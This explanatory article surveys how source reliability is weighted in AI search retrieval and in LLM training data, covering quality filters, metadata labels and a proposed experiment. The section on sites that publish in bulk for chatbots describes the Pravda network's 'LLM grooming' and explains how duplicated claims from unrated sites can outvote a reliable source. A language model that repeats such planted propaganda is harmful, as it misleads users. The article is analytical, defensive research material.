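| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, and a news search may well have turned up PolitiFact's own verdicts. The system did worse on the account on X, whose posts were recent and had less coverage to check against. Hwang and colleagues expect similar trouble with specialised subjects, and note that a reliable account could start spreading falsehoods overnight if somebody hacked it.

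*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to single documents, assuming that credible documents resemble one another in meaning. The system then adds the scores to the prompt or uses them to adjust the model's attention. Copying would distort these scores too, unless the system removed duplicates first.

### What AI search engines cite

The companies that run AI search engines don't publish their ranking rules, so researchers have to infer them from the citations. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. They compared the cited sources with the first page of results from Google and Bing.

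AI search engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 results from ordinary search. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. Of all the domains in the data, 37% appeared only in AI search, partly because the study compared six AI engines with two ordinary ones and counted only the first page of results. The AI engines also drew on less popular sites, so they may depend more than ordinary search does on unrated sites.

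AI engines chose fewer sources than Google and Bing, but those sources were no more credible, politically neutral or secure. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mostly covers news sites, while many of the queries were about entertainment and sport. Among news sources, ChatGPT was more likely than Google or Bing to cite Reuters and AP, while Google and Bing favoured broadcasters such as CNN. The data are from July and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

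### Ratings licensed to AI companies

An AI company can also buy professional ratings. NewsGuard began offering AI developers its scores in machine-readable form in February 2023, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. NewsGuard said the data would help models identify trustworthy sources, and encouraged companies to use it in training as well.

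Sibarium's main objection is that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, more than twice as high as Newsmax. That ratio alone proves little, because NewsGuard would class both a site with 45 points and one with 20 as unreliable. Sibarium also points out that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax.

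But the comparison does show why one score per site is a crude weight for retrieval. *China Daily* may be a reasonable source on when a railway in China opened but a very poor one on how prisoners there are treated. An AI company with the verdict on each criterion could also leave out the points for disclosure, which a state newspaper can earn by naming its owner and editors.

Licensing also makes the ratings harder to see. A reader who installs NewsGuard's browser extension can read why a site scored badly and disagree, but a chatbot's user may never learn that a rating kept a site out of the answer. If several AI companies bought the same ratings, they would share any mistakes in them.

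### Sites that publish in bulk for chatbots

The best-known attempt to exploit retrieval is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network was producing at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the sites' real audience was AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming".

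Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. The test covered 15 claims, and some prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it, so the result does not show what ordinary users would see. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a remedy for the problem.

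Later that year, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, sometimes only to warn about them. Most of the references were in answers about obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered. On this view, the network succeeds where it has little competition, and the best response is more good reporting on neglected subjects.

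The two results are compatible. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, which are the most likely to lead a search to the network's pages. Once those pages are retrieved, Schuster and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few copies of a claim in the prompt may be enough to outweigh a better source.

Blocking the network's known addresses is easy, but its operators can register new ones, so a system also needs a rule for unrated sites. If it assumes that they are right 60% of the time and counts each separately, six of them can outvote the regional newspaper in the example. If it gives them no weight until they have a record, a network of any size has no influence, but the system also ignores an honest new site with a true story that nobody else has reported. It can avoid that choice by counting sites that publish the same text as a single source, provided it can still recognise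 the copies after a language model has reworded them.

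## Weighting sources in training data

Sources can influence a language model long before it retrieves anything, through the text on which it trains. Developers choose which sites to collect text from. A quality filter, a program that scores pages, then removes most of them, and developers may use some of the remaining text several times. Together these steps can change the mix of sources a great deal, as in this invented example:

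| | Blogs | News site | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words collected | 900 million | 90 million | 10 million |
| Share that passes the filter | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Times used in training | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Words used in training | 90 million | 45 million | 36 million |
| Share of the words collected | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Share of the words used in training | 53% | 26% | 21% |

The encyclopedia ends up with 21 times its original share, although nobody has checked whether it is accurate.

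Developers can also label each text with its source, which lets the model learn different things from different sites without changing how much text comes from each.

### From Reddit votes to educational scores

OpenAI relied on users of the discussion site Reddit, rather than experts, to choose the training sources for GPT-2, released in 2019. It collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, a score based on other users' votes.

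*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of the 311,000 domains in OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText, supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and The Guardian supplied the most, but the Daily Mail, which Wikipedia's editors have deprecated, came ninth. Reddit's users were also politically unbalanced, with 43% liberal and 19% conservative in 2016. People also vote for links that are funny or infuriating, so a Reddit score of three karma is weak evidence that a page is accurate.

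To get enough text for GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. The company trained a classifier to tell ordinary Common Crawl pages from reference texts, which included Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Pages that resembled the reference texts were more likely to enter the training data. Reddit users' votes therefore affected the selection of pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

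Many newer filters rely on a language model's scores instead. The best known produced FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) describe this filter in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* A large model, Llama 3 70B, scored a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running it on the whole web would have cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to predict its scores. They kept only pages that scored at least 3, which cut the text from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion.

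DCLM, another widely used dataset from 2024, relies on a classifier that needs even less computation and compares pages with reference texts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) reports that these texts came from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Reddit users therefore still influence which pages models are trained on.

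These filters improve models' scores on standard tests. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) notes that a model with 1.71 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did better on three tests of knowledge and reasoning when trained on FineWeb-Edu than on unfiltered data. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher on science questions than models trained on RefinedWeb, a less selective dataset.

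Developers have since adapted the method to other languages and to small models. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares two filters for Arabic text. The educational filter produced the better model, although it kept 137 billion words and the other kept 171 billion. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers raised the minimum educational score from one stage of training to the next.

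Part of the improvement may come from choosing text that resembles the tests. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on data selected by several filters. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the filter that used ARC-Easy's own questions as its reference texts worked best. A filter chosen for its results on school science may remove few false claims about vaccines or elections.

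### Text quality and accuracy

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. Each of these school and area effects was small, and together they explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

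The researchers then tested the filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rated high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the shares of articles passing the filter would differ by only about two percentage points at any cut-off. Some articles from low-rated outlets were no doubt accurate, but a filter that detected reliability should still have shown a clear difference on average.

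The filter matched other standards of quality just as poorly. Its scores for 12,100 English-language exam essays correlated with the examiners' marks at only 0.12. It also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction. OpenAI needed to remove spam and boilerplate from billions of pages, and a filter can do that well without separating true reports from false ones.

Educational filters might do better, since a language model can recognise some falsehoods. Researchers could easily check this by running FineWeb-Edu's classifier on the same news articles. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz instead tested the classifier's sensitivity to style. They instructed a language model to reword 100,000 web pages to read like Wikipedia while keeping the information unchanged. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing. Two classifiers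 from the chipmaker Nvidia reacted more strongly on average.

Rewording may have made some pages clearer and therefore more educational. But it would presumably help false pages as much as true ones, and a propaganda network could easily reword its articles.

Nait Saada and colleagues used another test for quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should do better, even on messy text, than a model trained on messy text. They saw this pattern when they deliberately mixed clean and messy documents, but not when they sorted pages by a classifier's scores. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect similarity in style or subject.

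A filter can also score accuracy directly. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of excerpts on six criteria, including factual accuracy. A smaller model trained to predict GPT-4.1-mini's choices matched them on 91.7% of new pairs, and then scored 322 million pages. Language models trained on text selected with these scores did better on average across nine benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, although the researchers trained each model only once.

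This method comes closer to measuring reliability, but it still depends on what GPT-4.1-mini can detect in an excerpt of at most 512 tokens. The model may catch a wrong date for the French Revolution, but it is unlikely to catch an invented quotation from a local official. Because the method scores texts and not sources, a site's record of publishing falsehoods doesn't affect the result.

### Training with source labels

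Developers can show the model where text came from instead of removing it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this with invented biographies, which let them calculate exactly how much a model had learned. Each person in the useful biographies appeared 100 times during training. In some runs, seven-eighths of the text was "junk" biographies, which covered so many other people that each one rarely appeared.

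Without junk in its training data, the model stored about one bit of knowledge per parameter, or about 100 million bits for a model with 100 million parameters. Junk reduced the useful knowledge to a twentieth of that, or 5 million bits. When the researchers put the same marker in front of every useful biography, without specifying what it meant, the model stored half the original amount, or 50 million bits.

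Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to web pages would work in the same way. However, they did not test real domain names, and they defined junk as information that rarely appears rather than information that is false, so a myth repeated on thousands of websites would count as useful knowledge.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing reliability in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. The answers were consistent with definitions that had the first tag and contradicted those that had the second. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra,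 the training text gave xyz's occupation as queen.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. In testing, the model made more use of the new definitions that carried the first tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model had learned to weight a source's later statements by its past record, roughly as a reader does with a newspaper.

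When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This result is harder to explain, and it did not occur when they trained the model on all the data at once.

A good record can also make a source's errors more harmful. In another version of the experiment, definitions with the first tag were true 95% of the time and definitions with the second were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the first tag more than true definitions with the second. Reliability here also meant agreement with the rest of the training data, so if many sites repeated the same conspiracy theory, the model could arrive at the flipped solution, as truth discovery can.

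### Which labels help

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of ordinary web text from DCLM. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's real domain name before each page. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7% across ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domain names, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average as the MeCo model.

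On TruthfulQA, the one of the ten tests that covers common misconceptions, the model trained with domain names scored 38.5% and the ordinary one 35.2%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test has only 817 questions. If we treat the results as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is almost five points. The ordinary model with more training text scored 37.8%, and the researchers ran each version only once.

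When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the names did not have to mean anything. They consider two explanations possible. The model may have learned which strings went with informative text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, or it may have learned more easily because the text was sorted into groups, without learning anything about the groups' quality.

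The model learned to associate web addresses with kinds of text. It answered 60.9% of one set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of Fact Monster, a reference site for children, came before the question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that suited a test also improved its results, so a suitable-sounding address can help even when it has no reputation.

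In later experiments, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with each page's full web address needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training, but the gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. They could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

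*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests why examples are needed. In experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels became worse at inferring from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading. A longer prompt supplies the clues that the label provided during training.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then compared more kinds of label in the same setting. The averages cover nine tests.

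| Label before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| The rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| Educational score, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6% |
| Educational score, to one decimal place | 47.3% |

If reliability ratings behave like educational scores, labelling sites "reliable" or "unreliable" would barely help, while a score from 0 to 100 might. But a domain name already identifies the site, and a model can learn about a large newspaper from its thousands of pages. A rating would probably add most for small sites, which have too few pages for the model to learn from, but professional raters have covered those sites least.

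*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a large open model on text labelled by type, language, domain and source. The labels don't include a rating of how far to trust the text.

### An experiment still to be done

No published study appears to have weighted a training corpus by ratings of source reliability and then measured whether the model became more truthful. The nearest case is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), its developers trained it more often on text from the most reliable sources, to add knowledge and reduce invented answers. Nobody can say how much this helped without an otherwise identical model trained on unweighted text.

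Related experiments give reasons for doubt. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), further training on Wikipedia alone hardly made a model's writing more factual, although adding the article's subject to each sentence did help. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two sets of examples for a late stage of training, one checked against documents and the other filtered by the model's own estimate of what was true. The second set contained fewer claims that the documents supported, yet training on it led to more factual answers.

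Weighting by source may also reduce the amount of false text less than expected. Broniatowski and colleagues studied health posts and found false claims in about 5% of those for the more credible sources and 20% of those for the least credible. Suppose web pages contained false claims at the same rates, and low-rated sites supplied a tenth of the training text. Deleting those sites would reduce the share of pages with false claims only from about 7% to about 5%.

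A proper test would train several versions of the same model, each on the same number of tokens:

| Training text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | the starting point for comparison |
| Weighted by expert ratings of sources | whether the ratings make the model more truthful |
| The same weights, shuffled among sites of similar size and subject | whether repetition alone explains the change |
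| Weighted by educational scores | whether reliability adds anything to text quality |
| Weighted by a politically balanced crowd's ratings | whether the ratings have to come from experts |
| Unweighted, with each site's expert rating as a label | whether labels work as well as weights |

The last version would keep the false pages, which may be useful because a model can recognise a myth only if its training data included it. For the ratings, researchers could start with the expert scores that Kondrup and colleagues have already matched to domains in Common Crawl.

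*TruthfulQA* (2021) would not be enough to measure the effect of weighting sources. Researchers would need about 4,400 questions, more than five times as many as it has, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. They should write new questions about claims on which the sites in the training data disagree. Court records, official statistics or later events should settle the answers, because fact-checkers' verdicts also feed into some source ratings. Some questions should cover stories that highly rated outlets got wrong, such as AP's report on Przewodów, to show whether the weighting also passes their mistakes on to the model.

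Gao and colleagues put the training of their 1.6-billion-parameter model at roughly 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training all six versions three times would take 27,000 hours and cost a modest $54,000 to $81,000, assuming a price of $2 to $3 an hour. Models this small retain few obscure facts, so the questions would have to concern claims that appear often in the training text. If the expert ratings helped, researchers could repeat the main comparison with a model five times as large, at about five times the cost per run.
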